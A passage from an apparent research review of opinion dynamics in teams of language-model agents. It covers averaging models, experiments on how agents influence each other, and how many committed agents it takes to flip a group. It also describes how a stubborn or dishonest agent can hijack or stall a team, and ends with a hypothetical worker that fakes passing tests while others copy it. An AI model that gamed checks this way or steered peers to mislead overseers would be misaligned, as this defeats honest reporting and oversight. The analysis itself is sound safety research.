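Javed's claim of divergence does hold for two other rules. One is his printed update rule, which doesn't match his matrix and puts the sign on the listener's position instead of the critic's. The other is a rule in which the critic repels the listener, which he suggests when he describes an agent moving "away from the flawed premise".

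| Rule for a listener at x with a critic at y | What a loop of three critics does |
|---|---|
| x moves towards −y (Altafini's model and Javed's matrix) | all three go to 0 |
| x changes at the rate x + y (Javed's printed rule) | positions grow without limit |
| x moves directly away from y | disagreements swing back and forth, ever wider |

The first rule differs a little from what most people would call critique, because it can move the listener closer to the critic. If the critic is at 2 and the listener at −10, the listener moves towards −2.

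In Altafini's model, a loop of critics ends in indecision. If all three start 88% sure that they should proceed, they soon fall to 57% and end at 50%. An agent at 50% might still give a different answer each time someone asks, so the transcript could look like an endless argument even though the positions had settled.

Javed also concludes that an unbalanced network can't reach consensus, but agreement at 0 is a consensus, though not a useful one. And if a dominant agent stands outside the unbalanced loop, the followers may not go to 0. Suppose a leader stays at 1, B gives equal weight to the leader's value and the negative of C's value, and C copies B. The loop between B and C is unbalanced because it has one negative link, but both agents settle at 1/3, so the conflict weakens the leader's influence without removing it.

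Critique loops do sometimes continue without converging in practice. Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns warns that this can happen when a generator can't fix what a verifier objects to, and recommends limiting the number of attempts. But negative weights may be the wrong explanation. A good verifier usually describes what a correct answer would need, which pulls the generator towards the verifier's standard, just as the critic in the testing team pulled the planner towards 9 hours. The weight is then positive, and the loop fails because the generator can't meet that standard.

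## Whether language model agents behave like averaging agents

Groups of language model agents usually reach agreement at about the speed that DeGroot's averaging rule predicts, but often on a different position from the one it predicts. In those cases, the influence shares are of little use for predicting the result, because every agent also drifts towards the position its model tends to produce on the topic.

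### Right speed, wrong destination

Yazici and colleagues had 20 agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, exchange short written statements for 80 rounds. The topics included Bitcoin, veganism and remote work, and each agent started out for, neutral or against. Most of the networks were random directed graphs in which each possible arrow had a 15% to 35% chance of being included. The researchers prompted "self-confident" agents to give their own opinion a weight of 0.8 and "open-minded" agents a weight of 0.6, with the remaining weight going to their sources. A second model scored each statement, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 (against) to 1 (for). They ran 764 experiments.

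Disagreement shrank exponentially. In the Bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of the agents' scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. The number of rounds it took to halve closely followed the theoretical value,

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

which is about 3 rounds for λ₂ = 0.8 and between 6 and 7 for λ₂ = 0.9.

DeGroot's forecast of the end point is the average of the starting opinions, weighted by influence shares. It was badly wrong, with a typical error of 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted the final opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. With only for and against, it was right 60% of the time.

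This was a lenient test because the prompts stated the weights. In 108 further experiments, the prompts left the weights out, and the final spread of opinions was about twice as large (0.165 compared with 0.083). Some of the match in speed may therefore come from agents following instructions, and a team whose prompts contain no weights may converge less completely.

The topic affected the groups' final opinions much more than their starting opinions did. In 150 experiments, Yazici and colleagues gave most agents the same opinion at the start. Groups that began against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began in favour often turned against it. On veganism, the groups leaned in favour.

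It may seem odd that a rule can get the speed right and the destination wrong, but a small change to the rule produces exactly this. Suppose every agent gives a weight β to a fixed position b that its model favours, and the remaining 1 − β to the usual average:

x(t+1) = (1 − β) W x(t) + β b

The pull towards b is the same for all the agents, so it cancels out of the differences between them, which are multiplied by (1 − β)λ₂ each round. With β = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.8, this factor is 0.76, compared with 0.8 without the pull. Disagreement then halves in 2.5 rounds instead of 3.1, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. But after the agents have largely agreed, they keep drifting together to b, because the starting positions lose 5% of their remaining weight every round. After 80 rounds, less than 2% is left.

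### A common source that no arrow shows

The fixed position b acts as a stubborn agent in the influence graph. We can draw the model as an extra point with an arrow to every agent that runs on it. No arrow leads back, because the agents' messages to each other don't change the model's training. The model is then a dominant component, and it is the only one if none of the agents is stubborn.

Suppose the model behind the testing team is biased toward 20 hours of testing, and each agent gives this a weight of 0.05 and scales down its other weights. The whole team then ends up at 20 hours, including the planner and the critic, which the rest of the team doesn't influence in the original diagram. If the planner is stubborn and stays at 0 hours, the planner and the model are both dominant components, and the other agents settle between them, with the critic at 2.3 hours, W1 and W2 at 1.9, and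 W3 at 3.6.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control. The agents ran on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, and read posts along randomly generated links. The researchers fitted several versions of the averaging rule to some of the discussions and tested them on others. Adding a shared bias, which pulls every agent towards the same opinion, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Letting agents return to their original opinions, or listen more to agents with similar views, barely helped. On several topics, a version in which the agents ignored each other and moved only towards the shared opinion predicted as well as any other.

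We can use their fitted weights to estimate how far a leader could move a follower. An agent's weight on its own current opinion affects only how quickly its opinion changes, so its final opinion depends on how it divides the remaining weight. If a follower's only neighbour is a stubborn leader, the leader's share of the follower's final opinion is the weight on neighbours divided by the sum of the three weights below.

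| Model and topic | Weight on neighbours | Weight on own original opinion | Weight on the model's bias | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.172 | 49% |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.172 | 0.002 | 0.220 | 44% |
| Qwen3, climate change | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.200 | 33% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.371 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.289 | 1% |

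In DeGroot's model the last column would be 100% in every row. (Probine and colleagues warn that the bias term may also include effects of the prompts and of the way they scored opinions, so the true shares could be higher.)

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) studies the simplest case, in which two agents argue for five rounds. It tested six models on twelve statements, asking for each agent's opinion on both the statement and its negation to separate a real leaning on the topic from a habit of agreeing with whatever the question asserts. In all six models, the leaning on the topic explained more of the opinion changes than any other single factor. In the two most capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the effect of the other agent tended to be larger than that of the bias. But those two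 models also changed their opinions least, so the larger effect partly reflects a weak bias and doesn't mean that they were easy to persuade.

Brockers and colleagues also showed that training can move the bias. They fine-tuned copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on messages that expressed one level of agreement. The copy trained on strong disagreement drifted towards disagreement during discussions. The original Mixtral did not, even when prompted to disagree strongly.

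A shared bias can help the operators as well as harm them. If the model is biased towards what the operators want, that bias keeps pulling the team back from a bad agent's position.

### Groups that averaging describes well

Some studies report a much better fit. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, then looked for the table of weights that best reproduced the copies' opinions. They chose this question because models should have no strong opinion on it, although the name may still remind a model of the Bible. DeGroot's rule fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly, with a total error of 0.0087, compared with 0.11 for Qwen2.5 and 1.10 for Mistral Large.

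In a second set of discussions, the agents could also reread their own first message. He and colleagues fitted Friedkin and Johnsen's rule for anchored agents to these discussions. The total errors ranged from 0.11 for DeepSeek V3, again the best, to 1.65 for Mistral Large. The estimated susceptibilities were all above 0.8, so the agents gave little weight to their first messages.

These tests are easier than the one DeGroot's rule failed. Yazici and colleagues fixed the weights before comparing the forecast with the outcome, whereas He and colleagues chose the weights after seeing the outcome. A table for five agents has 20 weights that can vary freely, and 20 rounds supply only 95 values to match. Many of these values barely constrain the weights, because once the agents agree, any table of weights predicts no further change.

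Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, report that Friedkin and Johnsen's rule closely matches the behavior of groups of agents from several model families. This seems to conflict with Probine and colleagues' finding that anchors hardly matter, because the two groups of researchers define anchors differently. For Probine and colleagues, the anchor is the opinion an agent was assigned at the start, and the model's bias is separate. For Abedini and colleagues, it is the agent's private prior belief, which may come from its system prompt, its training or both. An agent that keeps returning to what its model was trained to think is therefore biased by Probine and colleagues' definition and anchored by Abedini and colleagues', and the equations for the two are nearly the same.

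The averaging rule also predicts agents' estimates fairly well when prompts supply the anchors. Liu and colleagues gave agents noisy private estimates of an unknown number, and in some runs told them to hold on to those estimates. When the prediction from the rule with anchors rose by 1, the group's actual final estimate rose by 0.88 on average, and the predictions accounted for 74% of the variation in final estimates. However, models have little prior opinion about an abstract number, and most questions that a working team faces, such as how much testing a program needs, are probably closer to the contested topics.

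### Influence that lasts as long as the text

In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) asked whether influence builds up inside agents or depends only on what they are currently shown. Five GPT-4o agents with different personas repeatedly judged gender stereotypes about occupations by assigning probabilities to a fixed set of categories. The study measured how far each new answer was from the agent's previous position or, if the agent had received the others' answers, from a blend of that position and those answers. This distance was about 20% smaller for agents shown the average of the others' answers than for isolated agents. Replacing the average with irrelevant text from Wikipedia removed the effect.

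In ten further runs, Liu switched the information about the other agents on and off. The departure averaged 0.046 in rounds with the information and 0.116 in rounds without it, which was close to the level of agents that never communicated. The reductions did not accumulate over the rounds, whereas the departure fell from 0.438 to 0.001 in ten rounds when agents had the information in every round.

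Liu takes this as evidence against DeGroot's model, arguing that the model's agents carry opinions from one round to the next and GPT-4o does not. This is only partly right, because DeGroot's agents carry over only their current position, which a language model agent can also have in its prompt. The two differ when the other agents go silent. An agent in DeGroot's model then keeps the position it had reached, but the GPT-4o agents went back to answering much as they would have alone, as an agent with a bias or an objective of its own would.

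The sample was small. The messages also contained each agent's own blended answer, with instructions on how heavily to weigh it, so the agents may partly have been copying their own answers. Still, the result suggests that deleting a bad agent's words from another agent's context should remove most of their influence.

### Measuring one update at a time

The most detailed test of the averaging rule looks at single updates. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, placed a model in a conversation where it had already stated its credence in a claim, meaning how probable it thought the claim was. It then read another participant's figure and gave a new one. The realised weight is the fraction of the distance to the other participant that the model moved:

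λ = (x′ − x) / (y − x)

Here x is the model's credence before the exchange, x′ its credence afterwards and y the other participant's. (This λ has nothing to do with the eigenvalue λ₂.) For an agent at 50% that hears 80%, for example:

| New credence | Realised weight | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.5 | it moved halfway, as an averaging agent might |
| 90% | 1.33 | it overshot the other participant |
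| 44% | −0.2 | it moved away |

Dhayalkar tested eight models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. He used 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were popular myths and 15 were claims that nobody can yet settle. For each model and claim, he tried every combination of seven starting credences, seven credences for the other participant and four wordings of the message. He also added control runs in which no other participant spoke, for a total of 73,080 runs. He calculated each credence from the probabilities the model gave to every possible two-digit answer, so random variation in its replies did not affect the result.

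Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the updates fell outside the range between the two credences, and 5% to 24% moved away from the other participant's credence. Averaging the two credences cannot produce either result. Dhayalkar concludes that no table of non-negative weights can describe such agents.

That is true of a table that lists only the agents, but adding the model as a source turns many of these updates back into averages. Suppose the agent at 50% hears 80% from the other participant, while its model leans towards 20%. If the agent gives a weight of 0.6 to its own view, 0.1 to the other participant's and 0.3 to the model's leaning, it ends up at 44%. The realised weight on the other participant is −0.2, so the agent seems to move away from that participant despite giving it a positive weight.

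Dhayalkar's control runs show which way each model drifts when it receives no messages. If we count only the updates that left the range against that drift, the share falls to between 4% and 13% for seven of the models but is still 38% for the smallest. Some updates therefore do break the averaging rule, but far fewer than the headline figures suggest.

The wording of messages also affects the outcome. In simulations that varied only the wording, groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents ended at an average credence of 0.76 when the messages were neutral and 0.48 when the speakers sounded certain. A listening weight therefore depends partly on the message, so an operator can't determine it from a diagram of the network.

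### What the network can still change

Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds on four kinds of network: complete, ring, star and small-world (mostly local links with a few shortcuts). Changing the network moved a model's final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. For example, Llama 3.1 groups ended at 0.14 on false claims and Gemma 3 groups at 0.79. He then simulated populations of 10,000 agents, using the measured updates in place of the models, and found that the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average.

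Dhayalkar's results do not show that operators can ignore who influences whom. One of the three assumptions he tests is that the group's plain average never changes. As he notes, this holds in DeGroot's model only if the columns of the table of weights add up to 1 as well as the rows. The original testing team follows DeGroot's rule exactly, yet its plain average falls from 19.8 hours to 3. Dhayalkar's measurements of pairs are still good evidence of bias. Two copies of a model that give each other equal weight should keep their average, but these pairs shifted it by between 0.07 and 0.25 per exchange.

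His measure of the network is algebraic connectivity, which describes how tightly a set of two-way links holds a group together. In DeGroot's model, it affects how fast the agents agree but does not determine what they agree on. If the agents' starting opinions are unrelated to their places in the network, the averaging rule predicts about the same average outcome on a ring, a star and a complete graph.

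Connectivity is also a different property from one-way reachability. Dhayalkar describes none of his links as one-way, and when every link in a connected network runs both ways, the dominant component is the whole group. Most of the other experiments have the same limitation:

| Study | Who could influence whom | Small dominant component? |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | all five agents read each other | no |
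| Brockers and colleagues | two agents read each other | no |
| Liu | each agent read the average of the others | no |
| Dhayalkar | two-way links | only where simulations included stubborn agents |
| Probine and colleagues | random links among 30 agents | not reported |
| Yazici and colleagues | random one-way links among 20 agents | probably in some runs, by chance |
| Abedini and colleagues | star or complete network with a stubborn attacker | yes, the attacker |
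| Liu and colleagues | most agents read mainly one hub | yes, in effect |

Yazici and colleagues assume that every agent can reach every other, but this would not always hold in their sparser networks. In a network of 20 agents where each arrow exists with a probability of 0.15, a given agent has a 4.6% chance of having no incoming arrows. Over the range of probabilities they mostly used, roughly one network in six should contain at least one such agent. If a network has only one and it can reach all the others, DeGroot's rule predicts that the whole group will converge to that agent's starting opinion. Their published data include the network for every run, so this prediction could be tested on those cases.

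Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this deliberately, by controlling how many sources each agent read. They scored every source by how much the agent saw of it and how central it was, raised the scores to the power 1/β, and showed the agent just enough of the top sources to make up 90% of the total. For example, two sources with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 get 53% and 47% of the total at β = 3, so the agent reads both. At β = 0.1 they get 98% and 2%, so it reads only the first.

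When attention is narrow and one agent is more central than the rest, nearly every agent reads that hub, and the hub reads one other agent. The hub and that agent form the dominant component. Liu and colleagues prove that the consensus then depends on only a few agents' information, however large the group is.

In one set of problems, each of 24 agents held a different clue and the hub was confidently wrong. The groups mostly followed the hub when attention was narrow, and widening it raised their accuracy by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the game Werewolf, 16 agents tried to identify a hidden enemy among them. The enemy sat at the hub, and widening attention raised accuracy by 0.61. Narrow attention also keeps useful clues from the agents, which could have explained the poor results by itself, but removing the misleading source eliminated the collapse.

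Most of these agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, which is also one of Dhayalkar's eight models. This model hardly responds when the network changes from a ring to a star, but it can adopt a bad hub's errors when it reads little besides the hub's messages.

In the theory, agent A cannot influence agent B if no path leads from A to B. This doesn't depend on averaging, so it holds however much the agents overshoot, move away from each other or follow a bias.

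### Stubborn language model agents

In DeGroot's model, a group eventually adopts the opinion of a single stubborn agent if that agent influences everyone else, directly or indirectly. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to language models.

In Dhayalkar's simulations, up to 10% of the 10,000 agents never moved from a credence of 0.95. Each of the others updated on one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. If they had moved halfway to that neighbour each time, then in a well-mixed population 10% of stubborn agents would have brought them almost 80% of the way to 0.95. The final average actually moved by at most 0.15. (Some of the populations were heading for 0.9 or more anyway, so the stubborn agents had little left to change.)

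Abedini and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion from experiments with real agents, in which one stubborn and persuasive agent could take over a group. Their attacker argued for its position, while Dhayalkar's agents received only a sentence with a number in it, such as "My estimate is 95%." This difference may matter a lot, because an argument should persuade a group better than a bare number does.

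The attacker's place in the network matters too. Abedini and colleagues derive formulas for the attacker's share of the group's final average opinion, using the fraction ψ of an honest agent's final opinion that comes from the agents it reads. This is the quantity in the last column of the table of fitted weights above, which ran from 1% to 49%. For a group of six in which honest agents divide their attention equally, the attacker's share is:

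| Attacker's place | ψ = 0.1 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 25% | 58% | 92% |
| Complete network | 18% | 31% | 70% |
| Outer point of a star | 17% | 23% | 56% |

The attacker is one of the six agents, so it accounts for 17% even if it persuades nobody. Under plain averaging (ψ = 1), every entry would be 100%.

A stubborn hub, such as an orchestrator that ignores its workers' reports, also has an advantage that grows with the size of the group. In a star where honest agents divide their attention equally, an attacker at an outer point has a share of influence that shrinks towards zero as more honest agents join, because the hub has more agents to read. An attacker at the hub keeps a share of at least ψ however many agents join.

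Dhayalkar found that stubborn agents mostly broke up agreement instead of persuading the others. When they made up 10% of the population, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama 3.1. But he counted a run as consensus only if the standard deviation of the final credences was below 0.12. If that calculation included the stubborn agents, some of the reported fragmentation may only reflect their own distance from the rest. For example, if 90% of the agents agree exactly on 0.4 and the stubborn 10% stay at 0.95, the standard deviation across all agents is 0.165, so the run doesn't count as consensus.

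Even so, a stubborn agent that convinces nobody can do damage if the team's rules require everyone to agree. One worker that never accepts the plan could hold up the release indefinitely, so a compromised agent that aims to cause delay would only have to keep refusing.

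## Why some models sway a group more than others

In most of the experiments so far, every agent ran the same model. Real teams often mix a strong model with cheaper ones, and some models may have more influence than others even when every agent has the same links. If agents with the same links averaged with equal weights, they would all have equal influence shares, so there is no reason to expect any model to lead based on the influence graph.

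### A game with no right answer

Researchers use the naming game to study why some models sway a group more than others. In this game, agents meet in random pairs and choose a name for the same thing. If all the agents run on one model and no name has an advantage, the winning name is random. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, attributes this to agents learning from each other's arbitrary choices, so an early random choice can spread to the whole group. Chance matters less in large groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the results for groups of 8 varied from run to run, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat" because of a slight bias toward it.

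In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from the same family in groups of 24, with eight agents per model. Each model had its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja". Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had received and started with 20 copies of its own model's label. In each interaction, a randomly chosen speaker read its memory and output one label. A randomly chosen listener then added that label to its memory and dropped the oldest one. The prompt offered no reward and didn't ask the agents to agree. The researchers rotated the labels among the models, so a catchy label couldn't explain the results.

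Each of seven model families (Claude 5, Gemini, Gemma 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5) was tested in 108 trials. In all seven, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's label least often. The largest Gemma 4 model's label won 78% of its trials, compared with 33% expected by chance. In typical trials, all the agents first moved towards a mixture of the three labels before the group settled on one, so the model did not win by refusing to move from its own label.

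The stronger model also had the advantage when only two models took part, with 12 agents each and a memory of six labels:

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Wins for the stronger model's label in 48 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 32 (0.67) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 (0.81) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 32 (0.67) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 40 (0.83) |

Three models of similar size from different families had much closer win rates. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a model leads mainly when there is a large gap in size, which they equate with capability. But the models in this mixture differed in capability despite their similar size. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2% and Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69.0%, yet they won about equally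 often. Size may therefore matter more than test scores, though one mixture is weak evidence.

### Assertion strength

Minegishi and colleagues explain the results by how each model turns its memory into output. Suppose there are two labels, and one of them fills a fraction m of an agent's memory. They model the probability that the agent outputs that label as

m + w m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

Here w is the model's assertion strength, which measures how much it amplifies the majority in its memory. At w = 0, an agent outputs each label as often as it appears there. If one label fills 60% of the memory, a w of 2.52 raises its share of the agent's output to 72%, and a w of 3.44 raises it to 77%. (The formula fails for lopsided memories. At w = 3.44, it gives a probability above 100% once a label fills more than about 71% of the memory.)

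The researchers estimated w from the agents' outputs in three families whose model sizes are public:

| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

An agent with a high w keeps outputting its original label fairly consistently as other labels enter its memory, as long as the original label is still in the majority. An agent with a low w soon outputs a mixture of labels. The group therefore receives the high-w agent's original label more often.

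To describe the whole group, let x_k be the share of its output that consists of label k, and w_k the assertion strength of the model that started with that label. Minegishi and colleagues define an energy,

E = −½ Σ_k w_k x_k²

which should fall as the group approaches agreement, much as a ball rolls downhill. When everyone outputs label k, the energy is −w_k/2. For Gemma 4, this is −1.72 for the large model's label, −1.59 for the medium model's and −1.26 for the small model's, so the large model's label lies at the bottom of the deepest valley. Moving downhill gives the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

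dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ_l w_l x_l²)

One unit of τ is the time an agent takes to replace its whole memory, about 20 rounds. A label spreads if its weighted share, w_k x_k, is above the group's average. When the three Gemma 4 labels each have a 1/3 share, the large model's label gains share at a rate of 4.3 percentage points per unit of τ, the medium model's label gains 1.6, and the small model's label loses 5.9. The large model's lead then grows, because a label spreads faster as its share increases.

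With only two labels, the equation implies that the first label spreads once its share of the output exceeds w_2/(w_1 + w_2). For the large model's label against the small model's, this threshold would be 42% with Gemma 4 and only 7% with Qwen 3.5. A few strong agents might therefore lead many weak ones, but Minegishi and colleagues always started with equal numbers of each model, so they did not test this.

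In all nine pairs of models within these families, the model with the higher assertion strength also had the higher win rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers estimated the strengths from the same trials as the win rates. In families available only through a company's API, such as GPT-5, the same method did not distinguish the large model from the medium one.

The equation also assumes that a label always spreads with the strength of the model that started with it. But a strong model that switches to a weak model's label then asserts that label strongly. In the 7% to 9% of trials that the small model's label won, the energy fell in only 42% to 72% of rounds, depending on the family. Minegishi and colleagues tried dropping this assumption. The new version described those trials better, but it made all the valleys equally deep, so it could no longer predict which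 label would win.

They conjecture that assertion strength comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Earlier research found that larger models are better at this. But the experiment did not measure in-context learning separately, so some other difference between large and small models could be responsible.

An agent that amplifies the majority can also be quick to give up its own view. The 2024 paper *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* found that the more advanced models of the time followed the majority more strongly. The strong models in the naming game started with memories full of their own label, so following the majority at first meant repeating that label. A strong model that joined a group after it had agreed on a different label might adopt the group's label instead.

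### How many committed agents it takes to flip a group

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) started with groups that already agreed on one of two names. Every agent remembered only successful interactions with that name. The researchers then made some agents "committed", so that they always used the other name, like the stubborn agents in earlier sections. Under the rules in the prompt, each agent gained 100 points when its name matched its partner's and lost 50 when it didn't. Most groups had 24 agents with a memory of five interactions, while the Llama 3 groups had 48 agents with a memory of three.

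The critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that flips the whole group, depended on the model and on which name was established. For each model, the "strong" name is the one its groups settled on more often when they started without any agreement.

| Model | Committed agents needed against the strong name | Against the weak name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
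| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weak name without any committed agents. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this, because Llama 3.1 agents picked the two names almost equally often in 10,000 first choices. Yet all 40 groups that started without agreement settled on the strong name.

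Below the critical mass, the committed agents kept using their name and most of the others kept theirs. Under plain averaging, even one stubborn agent would eventually have won. Assertion strength can account for the difference. Suppose a share p of a group is committed to a new name, the other agents have assertion strength w, and the new name fills a fraction m of their memories. For m to stay constant below 1, the formula for an agent's output requires

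p/(1 − p) = w m(1 − 2m)

The right-hand side is at most w/8, so if p/(1 − p) exceeds w/8, the group can settle only on the new name. At w = 0, any committed share is enough, as in plain averaging. The critical mass is 9% at w = 0.80, 24% at w = 2.52, and about 29% at w = 3.44 (counting negative probabilities as zero). This rough calculation ignores chance and any preference for one name, and the experiments above show that preferences matter a lot.

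Later studies found equally wide variation. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed minority of 3% could move a population of DeepSeek agents from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. An attacker could sometimes reduce the number of agents needed by first moving the group to a third word, though fewer than 10% of such detours lowered the total across both steps. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) estimated a critical mass for seven of twelve models, and none of the estimates fell within the 21% to 25% range for human groups.

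The committed agents' position in the network also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents using choice probabilities taken from four language models. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest links. A threshold measured in a group where all agents interact with each other can therefore make a real network look safer than it is.

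Opinions with real content can flip too. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions and found that fewer than 10% of agents could sometimes tip a group. In Dhayalkar's simulations, stubborn agents making up 10% of the group moved the average by at most 0.15. De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent everyone else's opinions, so it could see the majority directly, while Dhayalkar's agents read one neighbour at a time.

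In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones running on Gemma 3 27B and reversed the group's position on whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex. The group kept the new position after the stubborn agents left, so deleting a bad agent's messages may not undo its influence if the other agents are already repeating its opinion to each other. On renewable energy, however, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own bias brought the group back. The agents in this experiment had no memory and could not see their own previous opinion, which probably made them more conformist than agents in a working team.

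### Strong models in working teams

The naming game suggests that a strong misaligned model could lead a group in which all the links run both ways. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from questions with right answers. They put two copies of one model in a panel with a peer that was a different model. All three answered separately, then revised their answers over four rounds after reading one another's responses. In some panels, the researchers prompted the peer to defend a plausible wrong answer.

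A dishonest peer that was better at the task than the other two agents increased the rate at which they abandoned correct answers by 10.2 percentage points in the first exchange, compared with panels of three identical agents. One that was worse at the task increased it by only 0.4 points. An honest GPT-OSS-120B peer raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B agents on hard maths problems by 21.4 points by the last round, while a dishonest one left it 6.2 points lower than in panels of only Qwen 7B agents. Weaker dishonest peers could still do harm. On a set of factual questions, one had little effect at first but had lowered the others' accuracy by 4.5 points by the end.

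A weak orchestrator may have trouble resisting a stronger worker. None of these experiments has a weak model orchestrate a strong one, but several show that weak models give in more easily. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases where the group agreed on a wrong answer, while the smaller Flash-Lite did so in 3.6%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that when no peer supported the right answer, models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed to the wrong one 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for models with at least 27 billion.

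Speaking first may give the orchestrator more influence. In debates between one strong agent and two weak ones, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that the strong agent had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. An orchestrator normally speaks first because it assigns the work. The advantage of speaking first was smaller when the gap in capability was larger, so it may help an orchestrator least when a worker is much stronger.

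The largest model in a group won't necessarily have the most influence. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found that Claude Haiku, a small model, drew other models strongly towards its own style in debates, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to move. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when strong models outnumbered weak ones. *Physics of Agents* (2026) estimated that on factual questions, agents with the correct answer had more influence than agents with a wrong one. A misaligned agent gives up this advantage when it lies, but one that is usually right can still use its influence on the few occasions when it wants to mislead the group.

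An agent can adopt a strong model's label, or even its answer, without adopting its objective. The labels in Minegishi and colleagues' study had no meaning, so an agent that switched to one took on no new aim. In Ashery and colleagues' game, agents earned points by matching, and switching to the new name let them keep earning points. Nilayam and colleagues' agents may have accepted a wrong answer while still trying to find the right one. To show that an objective had spread, researchers would have to remove the strong agent, give the others a new task and see whether they still pursued the strong agent's aim.

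## How misconduct spreads from one agent to others by imitation

Suppose worker W2 in the testing team discovers that it can mark its tests as passed without running them. W3 notices the trick in W2's work and starts using it too. This is imitation, in which an agent adopts a behaviour because it saw another agent do it.

Under averaging with the original weights, W2's starting position makes up less than 1% of W3's position after ten rounds, and this share keeps shrinking towards zero. But W3 may go on using a trick it copied from W2 long after W2 has stopped, much as some of De Marzo and colleagues' groups kept a new opinion after the stubborn agents had left.

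W2 can't pass the trick to the planner, the critic or W1, because no path leads from W2 to any of them. Reachability therefore limits the spread under both averaging and imitation, but dominance matters only for averaging. The planner and critic still decide how many hours of testing the team plans, but two of the three workers are now faking the tests.

Weak links are also more dangerous under imitation than under averaging. Under averaging, if P gives W3's reports a weight of 0.01, W3 gains very little influence. But if P can learn a trick from a single report, it may not matter much that P rarely pays attention to W3.

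### The arithmetic of catching a behaviour

Let p be the chance that an agent adopts a behaviour after seeing it once. If each agent in a chain looks once at the agent before it, the behaviour spreads across n links with probability p^n. If one agent sees the behaviour k times, and each exposure independently has chance p of leading to adoption, the agent adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

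| Chance per exposure | Behaviour gets through five links | One agent adopts it after five exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 5% | 0.00003% | 23% |

A long chain protects the agents at its end only if p, the chance that an agent copies a behaviour each time it sees it, is well below 1 and each agent looks at the one before it only once or twice. If p is 30% and every agent looks five times, the behaviour passes through each link 83% of the time and through all five links about 40% of the time.

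In a large network, a behaviour keeps spreading if each adopter converts more than one other agent on average. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that each agent must meet more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that an adopter converts an agent it meets. That means at least four contacts if p is 30%, and more than 20 if p is 5%.

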